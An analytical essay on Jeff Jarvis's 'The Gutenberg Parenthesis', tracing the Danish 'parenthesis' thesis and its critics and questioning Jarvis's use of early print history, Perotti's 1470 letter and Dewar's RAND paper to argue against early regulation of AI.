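# Jeff Jarvis's "The Gutenberg Parenthesis" and the use of print history against alarm about AI

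## The idea of a Gutenberg parenthesis before Jarvis's book, 1962 to 2012

Jeff Jarvis, an American journalist and journalism professor, argues that the age of print was a five-century exception in the history of communication and that it is now ending. He thinks people can predict the effects of the internet or generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data) no better than people in the 1450s could predict what printing would do to Europe. He concludes that people today should be slow to become alarmed and slow to legislate.

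Jarvis created and edited the magazine *Entertainment Weekly*, wrote on media for *TV Guide* and *The Guardian*, and later held a chair in journalism innovation at the City University of New York, according to Plutopia News Network's *Jeff Jarvis*. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, Jarvis (2023) gave the history at book length. He took the title from literary scholars in Denmark, who had built on the work of two media theorists from the 1960s and 1980s.

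His case also relies on a term from sociology, *moral panic*, which he would later apply to the alarm about AI. Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted after two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, fought at seaside resorts in 1964. In Cohen's sequence, a condition, an episode or a group comes to look like a threat to a society's values. Newspapers present it in a stylised and exaggerated form, editors, clergymen and politicians take moral positions, and experts offer diagnoses. The apparent threat then fades from view, sometimes after leading to a new law. Cohen never denied that the fights took place. A moral panic is alarm out of proportion to the evidence, so anyone who uses the term needs to estimate the actual danger, not just show that past alarms were excessive.

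### What the Danish group inherited

The idea goes back to *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) by Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English. McLuhan held that a medium changes its users regardless of its content. He argued that print had accustomed Europeans to reading alone and thinking linearly, and that electronic media were reversing this effect. Armour's glossary entry *Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2026) quotes his best-known claim, that "electronic interdependence recreates the world in the image of a global village".

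Walter Ong, an American Jesuit who had studied under McLuhan, called the return *secondary orality* in *Orality and Literacy* (1982). He meant speech-like communication that comes back through electronic media in a society that can already read. Ong had the telephone, radio, television and sound tape in mind, which turn listeners into a group, as storytelling does in a society without writing. But he added, in a passage that Armour also quotes, that the new orality is more deliberate and self-conscious, and that it permanently depends on writing and print, since nobody could make or operate the equipment without them. So Ong did not describe a simple return to oral culture. The idea is also awkward to apply to the internet, where people mostly typed in the years when the Danish scholars were writing.

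McLuhan had written in aphorisms, without the archival evidence historians wanted. Elizabeth Eisenstein, an American historian, looked for that evidence, and in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) she explained how the press could have had such effects. Scribes introduced errors with every copy, whereas a printer could put the same page, table or map before readers in many cities at once, and those readers could send in corrections for the next edition. A text that existed in hundreds of matching copies was also hard to lose or corrupt. And because books now travelled widely, a scholar could compare two authorities at home and see where they disagreed. Eisenstein attributed much of the force of the Reformation and the new science to these changes.

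Adrian Johns, a British historian of science, replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that Eisenstein had credited the press with making print reliable, when people had done that. Readers in seventeenth-century London came across pirated editions, false title pages and careless texts, and could not assume that a printed book was what it appeared to be. Print became reliable only as the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, registered titles and disciplined its members, and as bodies such as the Royal Society worked out whose publications to trust. The two historians debated the question again in the *American Historical Review* in 2002 without settling it.

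This dispute matters a good deal to anyone who wants to draw lessons from print. If print's virtues came with the machine, patience was the right policy. If people had to build those virtues through registers, reputations and sometimes law, then the early history of print is partly a history of control, and its success did not come from waiting.

### The thesis from Odense

Lars Ole Sauerberg, a professor of literature at the University of Southern Denmark in Odense, came up with both the concept and the phrase. *The Book Out of Bounds* (Schatz-Jakobsen, Simonsen and Pettitt, 2015), a volume of essays for Sauerberg, dates the first formulation to the 1990s, when it mainly concerned literary theory. Thomas Pettitt, a colleague of Sauerberg's who works on folklore and early drama, brought it to an international audience in April 2007 at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology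 (MIT). A footnote in his paper there, *Opening the Gutenberg Parenthesis*, acknowledges his debt to Sauerberg and mentions no one else. Sauerberg's own short preface on the subject came out in the journal *Orbis Litterarum* in 2009, which is probably why John Naughton, a British newspaper columnist who reviewed Jarvis's book, dates the phrase to that year. Jarvis credits Pettitt, Sauerberg and their colleague Marianne Børch, according to Publishers Weekly (2023).

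The group set out its shared view in a position paper, which Sauerberg co-wrote and which went through several versions. In it, The Gutenberg Parenthesis Research Forum (2011) proposed that people looking back will see the years from about 1500 to 2000 as a period dominated by print, above all by the mass-produced book. It argued that texts before and after this period are less fixed. A blog or a wiki is never quite a finished product, and many unseen people contribute to it, so it can be compared to a manuscript. The Forum also made the much larger claim that printing had altered "the very nature of cognition" and that digital media would alter it again, partly back towards medieval and Renaissance habits, when creating meant reworking what already existed. The claim about texts can be checked by comparing texts, but the Forum supported its claim about cognition with hardly any evidence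 of how people in 1400 or 2000 actually thought.

The Forum had a stronger case on authority, and Sauerberg gave a good example in *The Encyclopedia and the Gutenberg Parenthesis*, a talk for the MIT conference of April 2009. He noted that the 1967 edition of *Everyman's Encyclopedia* left its articles unsigned, and supposed that for many users the look and weight of the volumes were authority enough. Someone who looks up the same subject online has to judge whether to believe the article while reading it.

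Pettitt's version is more concrete. For Pettitt, a work inside the parenthesis has three marks: it can be told apart from other works, it counts as the creation (and so the property) of a particular person, and it stays the same over time. These are close to what Jarvis and others call *print culture*, meaning the fixed texts, named authors, copyright and editorial authority that they attribute to print. Pettitt looks for the marks in Shakespeare, whose career he thinks spans the start of the parenthesis. The sonnets have them, since readers knew who wrote them and new editions mostly followed the old ones. The plays fit much less well. Around 1600 the popular theatres had two Hamlets, two King Lears and up to five plays about Henry V in repertory, all by different writers, and Pettitt doubts that audiences always knew or cared which one they were watching. No surviving evidence suggests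 that the theatres advertised authors, and seven of Shakespeare's plays appeared in print without his name before any appeared with it. A writer in 1654 recalled that a rowdy audience could make the actors perform parts of several plays in a single show. When the printer Richard Jones published Marlowe's *Tamburlaine* in 1590, he cut comic passages that he thought beneath his "gentlemen readers", and Pettitt sees this as a play moving into the parenthesis.

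The two scholars found a modern counterpart in fan fiction, the stories that readers write and post online about other people's characters. Starkman (2013) interviewed both scholars in Odense for *The future is medieval*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, and Sauerberg put the number of Harry Potter contributions at more than 600,000. This sounded medieval to Pettitt. Storytellers in the Middle Ages also added prequels, sequels and missing episodes to tales that nobody regarded as finished, and someone telling a story of King Arthur had no authoritative text to depart from. The likeness is real but limited, because fan writers work around a fixed and owned original. J. K. Rowling's seven novels remain unaltered, under copyright and with only her name on the cover, and fans know which chapters are hers.

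Neither man was especially optimistic about the prospect. In Nieman Lab's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2010), Pettitt said "we're in for a bad time" with the reliability of news, because people could no longer judge a message by its form, ranking bound books as the most reliable and street rumour as the least. When Starkman asked whether the loss of print might bring back the Dark Ages, Pettitt answered "Quite possibly" and talked of a digital feudalism. Sauerberg hoped for diversity. The idea that the parenthesis is closing does not imply that people will be better off afterwards, and Jarvis's optimism about that is his own.

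### Objections to the model

Speech, handwriting and print were used side by side. Michael Warner, a historian of print in early America, has stressed that media systems coexist, seldom die out and keep changing in response to one another. An Elizabethan could learn a ballad from a printed sheet, sing it in an alehouse and copy it into a notebook. Pettitt granted most of this from the start. In his 2007 paper, poetry passes through a "rather broad and fuzzy bracket" before the theatre does. According to *Confining Words, Expanded Worlds* (2010), a blogger's summary of his argument, he expected print culture and secondary orality to coexist. MIT Comparative Media Studies, announcing a forum with him, likewise described a period that varies "between societies and subcultures".

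The concession protects the model but limits its use. Pettitt suggested that parts of African American culture entered the parenthesis only in the second half of the twentieth century, as anonymous folk blues gave way to commercial rock music. By his own account, then, some people were entering the parenthesis at about the time others were starting to leave it. Because it opens at such different dates for a sonnet, a play and a blues song, the parenthesis is much more useful for describing what happens to a kind of work than as an event in the 1450s from which to count forward.

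Many historians of media also reject the idea that a medium has its own logic, which a society then follows. The British critic Raymond Williams argued against it in the 1970s, using television as his example. Early television could have developed in several directions, he argued, including towards a much better picture, but it became a poor-quality box in the living room because of how governments and companies organised broadcasting. Later viewers assumed that television was like that by nature. Johns argues similarly about print. The Danish scholars differed on this point. According to the position paper, changes in the "material conditions for cognition" change its form and content, whereas Pettitt told Starkman that media and society had so far changed together and that he was "not quite there yet" on whether one caused the other. He said his most speculative ideas were about how medieval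 people saw the world, as nodes in a web of kin and lords. His caution makes his version easier to defend but weaker as a forecast, because if the press did not cause the changes that accompanied it, nobody can predict the internet's consequences from its resemblance to a world before the press.

The word *return* is also a problem. A few hundred neighbours could watch a villager, while billions of people can look someone up online, and it seems forced to call both conditions the same lack of privacy. Pettitt's answer was to prefer "restoration", by analogy with the English monarchy, which came back after the Civil War to a changed country. Starkman pressed him further, pointing out that medieval society was hierarchical, while enthusiasts for the internet expect it to flatten hierarchies, and that a medieval story vanished once told, while the internet keeps a record. Sauerberg replied that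 new hierarchies would emerge. Pettitt said that links die, that old files become unreadable, and that an unalterable file is really still a book. This last point is too easy, since it assigns every stable digital text to the era of print by definition.

Tom Standage, a journalist at *The Economist*, kept the idea of a parenthesis but changed when it began. In *Writing on the Wall* (2013) he proposed a "mass-media parenthesis" that opened in 1833 with the *New York Sun*, the first one-cent newspaper. His version groups letters, diaries and even early print with Facebook. Pettitt answered him in an essay for Schatz-Jakobsen and colleagues, using the example of the broadside ballad, a song about a murder or a scandal printed on one side of a cheap sheet. By one estimate more than four million copies were in circulation by 1600, so a popular audience had fixed, one-way texts long before the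 penny press. This is good evidence against a clean start in 1833. Pettitt conceded, though, that ballads came out only when there was something to sing about, and that their writers took the news from regular newspapers. If Standage is closer to the truth, the early centuries of print were fluid and sociable, and the mass-circulation newspaper was the exception.

### Jarvis takes up Gutenberg

Books comparing the press to the computer were common well before Jarvis's, including *From Gutenberg to the Global Information Infrastructure* (2000) and *From Gutenberg to Google* (2006). Part of the appeal is that nobody can say where the effects of printing stop, so a speaker who likens a new technology to the press can promise enormous consequences without having to name any.

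Schatz-Jakobsen and colleagues list a *Huffington Post* article by Jarvis from November 2010 among the early journalistic uses of the Danish idea. In his book *Public Parts* (2011), Jarvis defended sharing one's life and work online, and used history both to convey the scale of the change and to calm fears about privacy. In a talk of January 2012, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Public Parts* (2012), he described a pattern in which a new technology arrives, people have no settled manners for it yet, and they take fright. His first case was the press, which some authors disliked because it fixed their ideas and names in public. He cited Jonathan Swift, who compared a published book to a prostitute. Swift was born in 1667, some two centuries after Gutenberg's Bible, so the remark is weak evidence of how people received the press when it was new.

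The second case, the portable Kodak camera, is better documented. Newspapers wrote of "fiendish Kodakers", Theodore Roosevelt temporarily banned photography in Washington parks, and in 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published the article that became the basis for a legal right to privacy in the United States. Jarvis told the same audience that privacy needs protection, so the Kodak scare is an odd example of fear for its own sake, because it led to something he values.

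Jarvis followed Eisenstein on the benefits of print. He told the Carnegie Council that scholars had to travel to books before the press, and that print then brought the books to them, so they could compare texts, which led to the scientific revolution. In that part of the talk, he didn't mention the guilds and learned societies in Johns's account.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of technology writing, reviewed the book in *The Internet Intellectual*, published in The New Republic in November 2011. Most of the review is about privacy, political theory and Jarvis's prose, and much of it is abusive. At the end, Morozov complained that internet intellectuals pick a point in the distant past, almost always the printing press, and draw a straight line "from Gutenberg to Zuckerberg" as if the Thirty Years' War and two world wars had never happened. He wrote that the references to Gutenberg lend gravitas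 to "wildly ahistorical notions", but he disputed no particular claim about early printing. Morozov's earlier charge that Jarvis credits technology with good outcomes and blames society for bad ones is a stronger objection to the use of print history. Someone who reasoned that way about the press would credit Gutenberg with modern science and blame human nature for the wars of religion. Morozov also quoted Jarvis's warning that regulating a new technology for the bad it might do "also cuts off the possible good", and objected that Jarvis never went on to discuss the principle.

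Jarvis answered Morozov line by line in openDemocracy's *Intellectuals against the public sphere*. He called Gutenberg "the clearest historical analog" for the present, pointed out that the book did cover some of the developments in between, such as the rise of mass media, and named the Danish project among his sources. He also said he expected "inevitable change with no inevitable outcomes", a more careful position than the one Morozov attributed to him. He did not explain in the reply why the printing press should be a better guide than the telegraph or broadcasting.

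In 2012 Jarvis published a short e-book about Gutenberg, *Gutenberg the Geek*, which Naughton recalls as a portrait of "the world's first technology entrepreneur". Jarvis described Gutenberg as the founder of a start-up, with a process to keep secret, heavy costs before the first sale and an investor to satisfy. The comparison fits what historians know of Gutenberg's finances. Johann Fust, who had lent him the money, sued him in 1455, and Gutenberg lost much of the business. Jarvis had also turned his attention from the period to Gutenberg himself. Sauerberg and Pettitt had little interest in the man, and their thesis does not depend on who cast the type.

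## The 2023 book and how scholars and critics received it

*The Gutenberg Parenthesis* is mostly a history of printing. Farrell's (2023) review, *Jeff Jarvis's The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, lists the chapters with their page ranges. The first of the book's three parts introduces the Danish thesis in about twenty pages. The second, "Inside the Parenthesis", covers the world before Gutenberg through the media industries of the twentieth century in nearly 120 pages. The third, "Leaving the Parenthesis", has about ninety pages on what ought to come next.

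### The timeline

In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Jarvis gave a chronology of early printing. He starts with Gutenberg's Bible of about 1454, and thinks Gutenberg only wanted to automate the work of scribes. For the next fifty years printers made books that looked like manuscripts. Title pages, page numbers and indented paragraphs were in place by about 1500. By then, Jarvis says, the trade was in trouble because investors had put in too much money and readers had all the ancient authors they wanted. He says Martin Luther's quarrel with the Church rescued it after 1517.

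Jarvis sees the first great rush of invention with print around 1600, with Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's *Don Quixote*, the newspaper, and a market for printed plays. The Statute of Anne, the British copyright act, followed in 1710. The machinery hardly changed until after 1800, when printers adopted steam presses, wood-pulp paper and, later, typesetting machines. Before that, the average American daily sold about 4,000 copies, which Jarvis compares to a good email newsletter. Afterwards the figure rose to hundreds of thousands and then millions. In 1893 publishers began selling magazines for ten cents, at a loss on every copy, and made the money back from advertisers. Radio became print's first major competitor in the 1920s, and television followed in the 1950s.

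The dates are mostly sound, but the story is oversimplified. In Rome, for instance, the glut of classics came well before 1500. Torch recounts in *Living in a World of Words* (2024) that Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, who ran one of the city's first presses, had bankrupted themselves by 1472, and their editor was asking the pope to help them. According to the historian John Monfasani in *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988), works by ancient authors made up only about 12% of the books printed in Rome before 1501, and most of those dated from the early years. Well before Luther, Roman printers had found other things to sell.

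### Late uses, and inventions that can be replaced

Jarvis's most repeated lesson is that people discover a medium's uses long after the technology is invented. He thinks the internet is still at an early stage. He told Publishers Weekly that online newspapers and magazines still look like printed ones, and that he had not yet seen anything online to match what Cervantes and Montaigne did with print.

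Johann Carolus of Strasbourg, who printed the first newspaper in 1605, was already selling handwritten newsletters and turned to the press because copying them took too long. He also needed a regular post to bring him the news. The 150-year delay between the printing press and the newspaper was therefore due to more than the time people needed to understand what a press could do.

A society may also have to live with a technology's consequences well before it has worked out what the technology is good for. By Jarvis's own dates, the Reformation began about sixty years after Gutenberg's Bible, long before the newspaper, the modern novel or copyright. He told the World Economic Forum that the Catholic Church did not see what was coming with Luther and tried to take control too late.

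Jarvis also argues that because people invented copyright, authorship and the mass audience, people can replace them. He calls copyright the first real business model for print, and says that Parliament created it to turn creative work into a tradeable asset, not to protect creators. The evidence partly supports this. London booksellers lobbied hard for the statute, which gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, fourteen years of exclusive printing, with another fourteen if the author was still alive. But authors did gain a legal right that they could keep or sell.

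Both the author's claim and the protected market existed before 1710. In February 1545 the Venetian Council of Ten forbade anyone to print or sell a book without the author's consent, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive. By then Venice had been granting printers and booksellers exclusive rights to particular titles for decades. These cases count against Jarvis's date but support his larger point, since they suggest that governments put copyright together piece by piece. They do not show that people can drop copyright without loss, because a recent invention may still do a job that nothing else does.

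Jarvis feels more strongly about the mass audience. One chapter is titled "Death to the Mass". Farrell quotes him celebrating the end of a "Mass Parenthesis" while saying of Gutenberg's, "I do not cheer its end". In the interview, Jarvis described early print as a conversation in which Luther and the pope answered each other by writing and burning books. He blamed steam and industry for ending that conversation. He also said that the television newsman Walter Cronkite's sign-off, "And that's the way it is", was untrue for many Americans.

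This brings Jarvis much closer to Tom Standage's later starting date. Much of what Jarvis wants to leave behind is then only two centuries old, and the fifteenth century is a less useful guide to leaving it. Montaigne also fits the scheme poorly. In the interview, Jarvis counts Montaigne's essays among the great things people eventually did with print. But according to Pritha Mukherjee's review in *SHARP News*, in the book he also contrasts their solitary voice with the dialogue in Thomas More and Luther, and says they encouraged the idea that only qualified people should write.

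### Niccolò Perotti and the bad edition of Pliny

Jarvis supports his case for new institutions with a quarrel among scholars in Rome. In 1470 Sweynheym and Pannartz printed the *Natural History* of Pliny the Elder, an enormous Roman encyclopedia. Their editor was Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who worked for the pope. Torch reports that the second half of Pliny went from manuscript to print in four months, and that Bussi had only two weeks for a later volume. Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and the author of a Latin grammar, found the Pliny edition full of mistakes.

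According to the scholar Martin Davies, quoted in History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, Perotti had thought printing a wonderful gift until he saw this edition. He then realised that men of slight learning could publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies, with nobody to check it. He wanted the pope to appoint someone to do the checking. Wood (2011) quotes the proposal in English in *New technology and the call for censorship*. The appointee would "prescribe to the printers regulations governing the printing of books", "examine and emend" each book, and limit the editor's "reckless advertisement" of his own views.

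According to Jarvis, Perotti wrote to the pope in 1470 to say that something must be done. The date is right, though scholars have disagreed about it. Giovanni Mercati, whose work on Perotti's life is the standard study, dated the letter to 1473 and saw it as a sort of advertisement for the edition of Pliny that Perotti published that year. But Monfasani noticed that the letter compares Cardinal Marco Barbo to Maecenas at Caesar's side, a compliment that made sense only while Barbo's uncle, Pope Paul II, was alive. Paul died in July 1471. Bussi also complained about critics of this kind in a preface he wrote before the end of August 1470. History of Information still gives 1471.

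Perotti actually addressed the letter to a fellow humanist, Francesco Guarneri, not to the pope, as recorded in TEXT-inc, the Bodleian Library's catalogue of early printed texts. Wood makes the same mistake as Jarvis and adds that the pope did not take up the proposal. Paul II may never have considered it. Monfasani notes that the pope had little interest in literary quarrels and did not even read the prefaces that Bussi addressed to him.

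Jarvis says the letter was "not really a call for censorship", and that Perotti was anticipating the institutions of editing and publishing. He is right about the motive, which was accurate Latin. Monfasani, who does call it censorship, writes that it had "absolutely nothing at all to do with religion, morals, or politics". But Rome already had an editor in 1470, the man Perotti was complaining about, and Perotti was asking for an official with power over every editor and printer in the city. A printer in Rome could not have avoided the pope's examiner in the way that an author rejected by one publisher can try another.

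The clause about editors' opinions also fits badly with Jarvis's reading. Perotti hated the prefaces that Bussi attached to classical texts and struck them out of his own copies. Torch quotes him asking what could be more shameful "than to put a sewer next to an altar". A rule against prefaces would have restricted what an editor could say, even if it also kept errors out of Pliny's text.

Authorities soon adopted similar methods for other purposes. In 1479 Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to police nearly every aspect of printing there, and in 1515 a church council required clergymen to approve books before publication. Like Perotti, the council relied on an official to examine each book before sale, though it wanted orthodox texts rather than good ones.

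The later history of Pliny's text supports Jarvis better than Perotti's letter does. Another scholar, Giorgio Merula, sent a list of sample errors from Venice in early 1471 and asked a friend to show it to Bussi. A few prefaces later, Bussi used much of his preface to the works of Cyprian to explain how he had corrected the Latin. When Bussi left to become papal librarian, Perotti got the chance to edit for the same printers. After Perotti's own Pliny appeared in 1473, a rival, Domizio Calderini, accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places. Scholars exposed one another's mistakes in print, often out of spite and without any censor's involvement, and later editors had the corrections to work from.

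Monfasani's study also describes a good example of the kind of person Jarvis thinks Perotti was anticipating. Antonio Moreto, a bookseller in Venice, found manuscripts, commissioned scholars to correct them and saw them through the press. One of those scholars wrote that printers who did without Moreto's advice usually ruined their books. Yet Moreto also published letters that famous humanists had written to other people as if they were addressed to him. He arranged a second edition in 1506 because the first had so many errors, but the second was full of errors too. He also asked the Venetian government for exclusive rights to the titles he planned to print, so even this early institution for finding good work relied on the state to keep competitors away.

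### Institutions for good work

Jarvis advises spending less effort on suppressing bad speech and more on finding, supporting and recommending good speech. He compares the Vatican's Index of Forbidden Books to a game of Whack-a-Mole. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, he raised a lot of money for projects against disinformation, and he now thinks it was a mistake to concentrate on the bad.

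Jarvis does not expect the old institutions to do the job. In his 2023 blog post *Journalism is lossy compression*, he wrote that editing and publishing, which people created to give print its authority, "are proving inadequate". There is too much speech online for editors to read. He admits that nobody has yet built the replacements. Until someone does, he wants people to go back to judging by reputation. Before print, a traveller trusted an innkeeper who was known to tell the truth. Early in the Covid pandemic, Jarvis made a public list of 600 experts on Twitter, whom he trusted because he knew their credentials and where they came from.

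The list illustrates both what he has in mind and why it is difficult. The experts' credentials came from universities, hospitals and journals, which are among the institutions he thinks the new medium has outgrown. Twitter cooperated at first, asking Jarvis to help verify some of the experts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and within six months it had withdrawn the old verification badges and was selling new ones by subscription. A badge no longer meant that anyone had checked who the writer was.

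### Reviews and endorsements

Few historians of print have reviewed the book. Mukherjee's review comes closest to a verdict from the field, since *SHARP News* belongs to the main international society for the history of authorship, reading and publishing. She calls the book a "brilliant compilation" of research from several disciplines and recommends it for introductory courses in book history. H-Soz-Kult, a German review service for historians, praised Jarvis for making scholarly work accessible to general readers, in a passage that the publisher quotes and the bookseller Schweitzer reproduces. Richard Ovenden, who runs the Bodleian Library, found it "fast and compelling" in the *Financial Times*.

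Journalists and writers on technology liked it for similar reasons. Naughton thought it the best general account he had seen of how print developed. In *The Guardian*, Houman Barekat called it "a refreshingly sanguine take". The journalist James Ball, reviewing it for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, described it as at least "a valuable provocation" about how mass communication should work. *Choice*, a review magazine for American academic librarians, named it an outstanding academic title for 2024.

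The publisher also printed praise from two well-known historians of the book. Andrew Pettegree of St Andrews called Jarvis "the ideal guide" to the history of communication. Leah Price of Rutgers, who called the book a polemic, wrote that nobody had thought as nimbly about how communications shape societies. These are jacket endorsements, which aren't expected to include objections, so they should count for much less than a review.

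The praise is mainly for how Jarvis brings together other people's research. Mukherjee and Naughton do not check his use of particular episodes, such as Perotti's letter. The Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, found little new in the history.

Reviewers liked the last part of the book less. Naughton writes that Jarvis "seems to lose his way" when he reaches the end of the age of print, partly because eras change slowly and the signals are contradictory. Mukherjee supports the call for institutions but thinks it impractical to expect governments and the big technology companies to build them together, because the past thirty years suggest that the companies are not always motivated by a desire for productive public debate. She adds that Jarvis celebrates what users make online without asking who profits from their unpaid work. The Morning Star similarly complains that he never addresses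 who owns the internet. What happened at Twitter supports both complaints. Jarvis wants to return conversation to a human scale, but much of it now takes place on a few services whose owners can change the rules when they like.

Mukherjee also points out that print was more collaborative than Jarvis allows. She mentions the small presses of the early twentieth century and PEN, the international association of writers. If people still made literature together at the height of the mass press, solitary authorship and one-way publishing were habits of only part of the print world, and the internet has less collaboration to restore.

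Farrell, who has written at length on Walter Ong, doubts that the age of print has ended, partly because people still have printers attached to their computers. This does not answer the thesis, which is only that print is losing its dominance. He is more persuasive when he says that using the internet means looking at a screen, much as reading means looking at a page. Ong's history centered on a shift from hearing to seeing, and Farrell suspects that Jarvis has not understood this. By Farrell's count, Jarvis mentions Ong on only three pages of the main text.

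The Morning Star also complained that Jarvis, like most Western historians, ignores China's use of movable type 400 years before Gutenberg. Jarvis does know about the earlier history. He told the World Economic Forum that it was "important to say that print was first used in Korea and China", but he said it in passing and went straight on to Gutenberg, where his timeline starts. Korean monks printed a book with metal type in 1377. Chinese printers mostly kept carving whole pages in wood, which suited a script with thousands of characters, and they built a large book trade that way. Neither country went through anything like the Reformation as a result. Comparing them with Europe would help to separate the effects of the press itself from the effects of how Europeans used it, but a history that begins in Mainz leaves out that comparison.

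## Print history as a reason not to regulate AI early

In November 2023 Jarvis took his history of print to the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Summit in San Francisco, where executives, officials and academics had met to discuss rules for AI. He asked people to imagine holding the same meeting about print in 1480, when the delegates would have had no sense of what anyone would go on to do with the press. In his interview there with the World Economic Forum, Jarvis didn't lay out his case against early control step by step, but it amounts to this:

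1. In the first decades of print, nobody could foresee its most important uses and effects.
2. AI belongs to the same change as the internet ("it's a continuum"), and that change has got about as far as print had in 1480.
3. So nobody can yet say what AI is for, or what rules about it ought to prevent.
4. Countries that tried to control the press fell behind.
5. The change is slow enough for people to deal with the harms as they appear.

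Therefore governments should study AI now and not try to control it yet.

Jarvis said of the internet, "It's too soon to think we can control it," and added that it was already late to start studying it. He asked those who wanted control what they were trying to prevent. That is a fair question, and in some cases people can already answer it. For example, they can recognize that a chatbot makes up court cases without predicting how people will use chatbots decades from now.

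### Gutenberg years

Jarvis dates the internet in *Gutenberg years* by adding the years since the commercial browser appeared in 1994 to 1454, the date of Gutenberg's Bible. This puts 2023 at 1483, which he rounds to 1480, and 2026 at 1486. He has also used looser counts. In the interview he put the browser about a third of a century back, which would give 1487, and in an essay quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Nothing is so painful to the human mind* he counted a quarter of a century and got 1480. The choice of starting point matters much more than these differences of a few years.

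| Start of the count | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet (1969) | 1508 | 1511 |
| Commercial browser (1994) | 1483 | 1486 |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 1455 | 1458 |

If the count starts with ARPANET, 2026 corresponds to 1511, six years before Luther's protest, and there is reason to expect an upheaval soon. If it starts with ChatGPT, 2026 corresponds to 1458, when printing had barely left Mainz. The later start seems to help Jarvis, because it makes any forecast even more premature, but it also shows how badly the two timescales match. Within fourteen months of ChatGPT's release, a New York judge had fined lawyers for citing cases ChatGPT had made up, and *The New York Times* had sued its maker, OpenAI, over copyright. By the equivalent date in print, 1456, the best-known lawsuit about printing was Fust's, over a loan.

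The advice to wait also relies on harms arriving as slowly as good uses do, and the record of print is mixed on this point. Jarvis mentions that early printers produced indulgences, the certificates remitting punishment for sin that Luther would attack. Mainz printers were producing them by 1455. In 1486, which corresponds to 2026 in Jarvis's comparison, a press in Speyer is thought to have issued the *Malleus Maleficarum*, Heinrich Kramer's manual for finding and trying witches. The full harm was slow to arrive, since the worst of the witch trials came about a century later, but print was put to this harmful use well over a century before *Don Quixote*.

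Jarvis concedes that pace is "probably where my argument is most vulnerable". People tell him that AI is moving much too fast for the comparison with print to hold. He replies that the change has barely begun and may go further than anyone expects, which he finds frightening but also comforting, since "it means we have time". This doesn't address the objection, because a change can take centuries to finish and still do a lot of damage in its first ten years. By his own chronology, the press hardly changed before 1800, so Europeans had three and a half centuries to get used to one machine, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Speed is a problem for regulators too, because a detailed rule about one year's models may be useless for the next year's.

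Jarvis acknowledges that the first transition was violent. "We got a Thirty Years War," he said, along with some peasant wars, but "we figured it out". The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, which is 2158 in Gutenberg years, and killed several million people. Print was only one of its causes. Still, calling a transition that included such a war a success sets a low bar, and most of the people who lived through it saw little of the eventual benefit. Jarvis said he was confident that people can manage the present change, "not that we will".

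### Did control hold countries back?

Jarvis cited James Dewar, a researcher at the American policy research institute RAND, for the claim that countries fell behind when they tried to control the press. Dewar's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998) argued for leaving the internet unregulated, and Jarvis summarised that conclusion accurately. The evidence for it is thin. Dewar spent four weeks on the paper, took most of the history from Eisenstein and from reviews of her book, and called the result "speculation of the highest order". The comparison between countries takes up a few paragraphs near the end.

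Two of Dewar's cases, China and Korea, have little to do with control. He says printing failed to transform China because of the Chinese script and ink that worked poorly with metal type. Korea had a new alphabet of twenty-five letters in 1446, but its scholars and printers kept using Chinese characters. In the Islamic empires, by his account, rulers suppressed the press until the nineteenth century, which is closer to a ban than to regulation. The remaining case is Catholic Europe, where censors made it risky to print Copernicus, while Protestant printers in the Netherlands kept the new science in circulation.

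Dewar concluded that the countries that regulated the press least "gained the most", but he offered no measure of regulation, and England doesn't fit his conclusion well. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, the Licensing Act of 1662 prohibited publishing any literary work without a prior licence. The Act was in force in 1687, when Newton's *Principia* was published with the licence of Samuel Pepys, president of the Royal Society, on its title page.

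Dewar was also more cautious than Jarvis's summary suggests. He thought it unwarranted to conclude that the age of networks would unfold as the age of print had, and he wanted someone to study how people in the early centuries of print had dealt with its propaganda and pornography. As Jarvis says, Dewar wanted societies to reach the unintended consequences quickly, but he also warned that those consequences could overrun slow institutions, including governments, as they had overrun the Catholic Church. He wanted these institutions to experiment with policy, which is hard to reconcile with waiting.

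The economists Blasutto and de la Croix have since measured the Catholic case much more carefully in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023). They gathered records of nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked the names against the Church's lists of forbidden books. The median Italian scholar of 1470 to 1539 had 93 publications, including later editions. By 1680 to 1749 the median had fallen to 27, while in Great Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137 over the same period.

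Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate how much of the Italian decline was due to censorship. In the model, each generation of authors draws its ideas from the previous generation's books, and printers choose between books that conform to Church teaching and books that don't. When the Church bans some of the non-conforming books, the next generation has fewer non-conforming ideas to draw on, and fewer people become non-conforming authors. They estimate that banning 18% of non-conforming books cut the share of non-conforming authors from 52% to 29%. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher (which is not the same as 43% more books). About half of this effect came from talented people moving to safer subjects. Italian incomes also fell in these centuries, but if they had not fallen, the same average would have been only 12%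 higher.

These figures depend on the model because there is no real case of Italy without an Index to compare. Blasutto and de la Croix also say they are not trying to link censorship directly to economic growth. Their study therefore supports Dewar on scholarship but doesn't settle his larger claim about which countries prospered. The dates are also a problem for Jarvis. The first Roman Index appeared in 1559, more than a century after Gutenberg's Bible, or 2099 in Gutenberg years. Several of the books the Church then banned had circulated freely until the sixteenth century. The study measures the effect of harsh rules that came late, so it can't show that early rules do harm.

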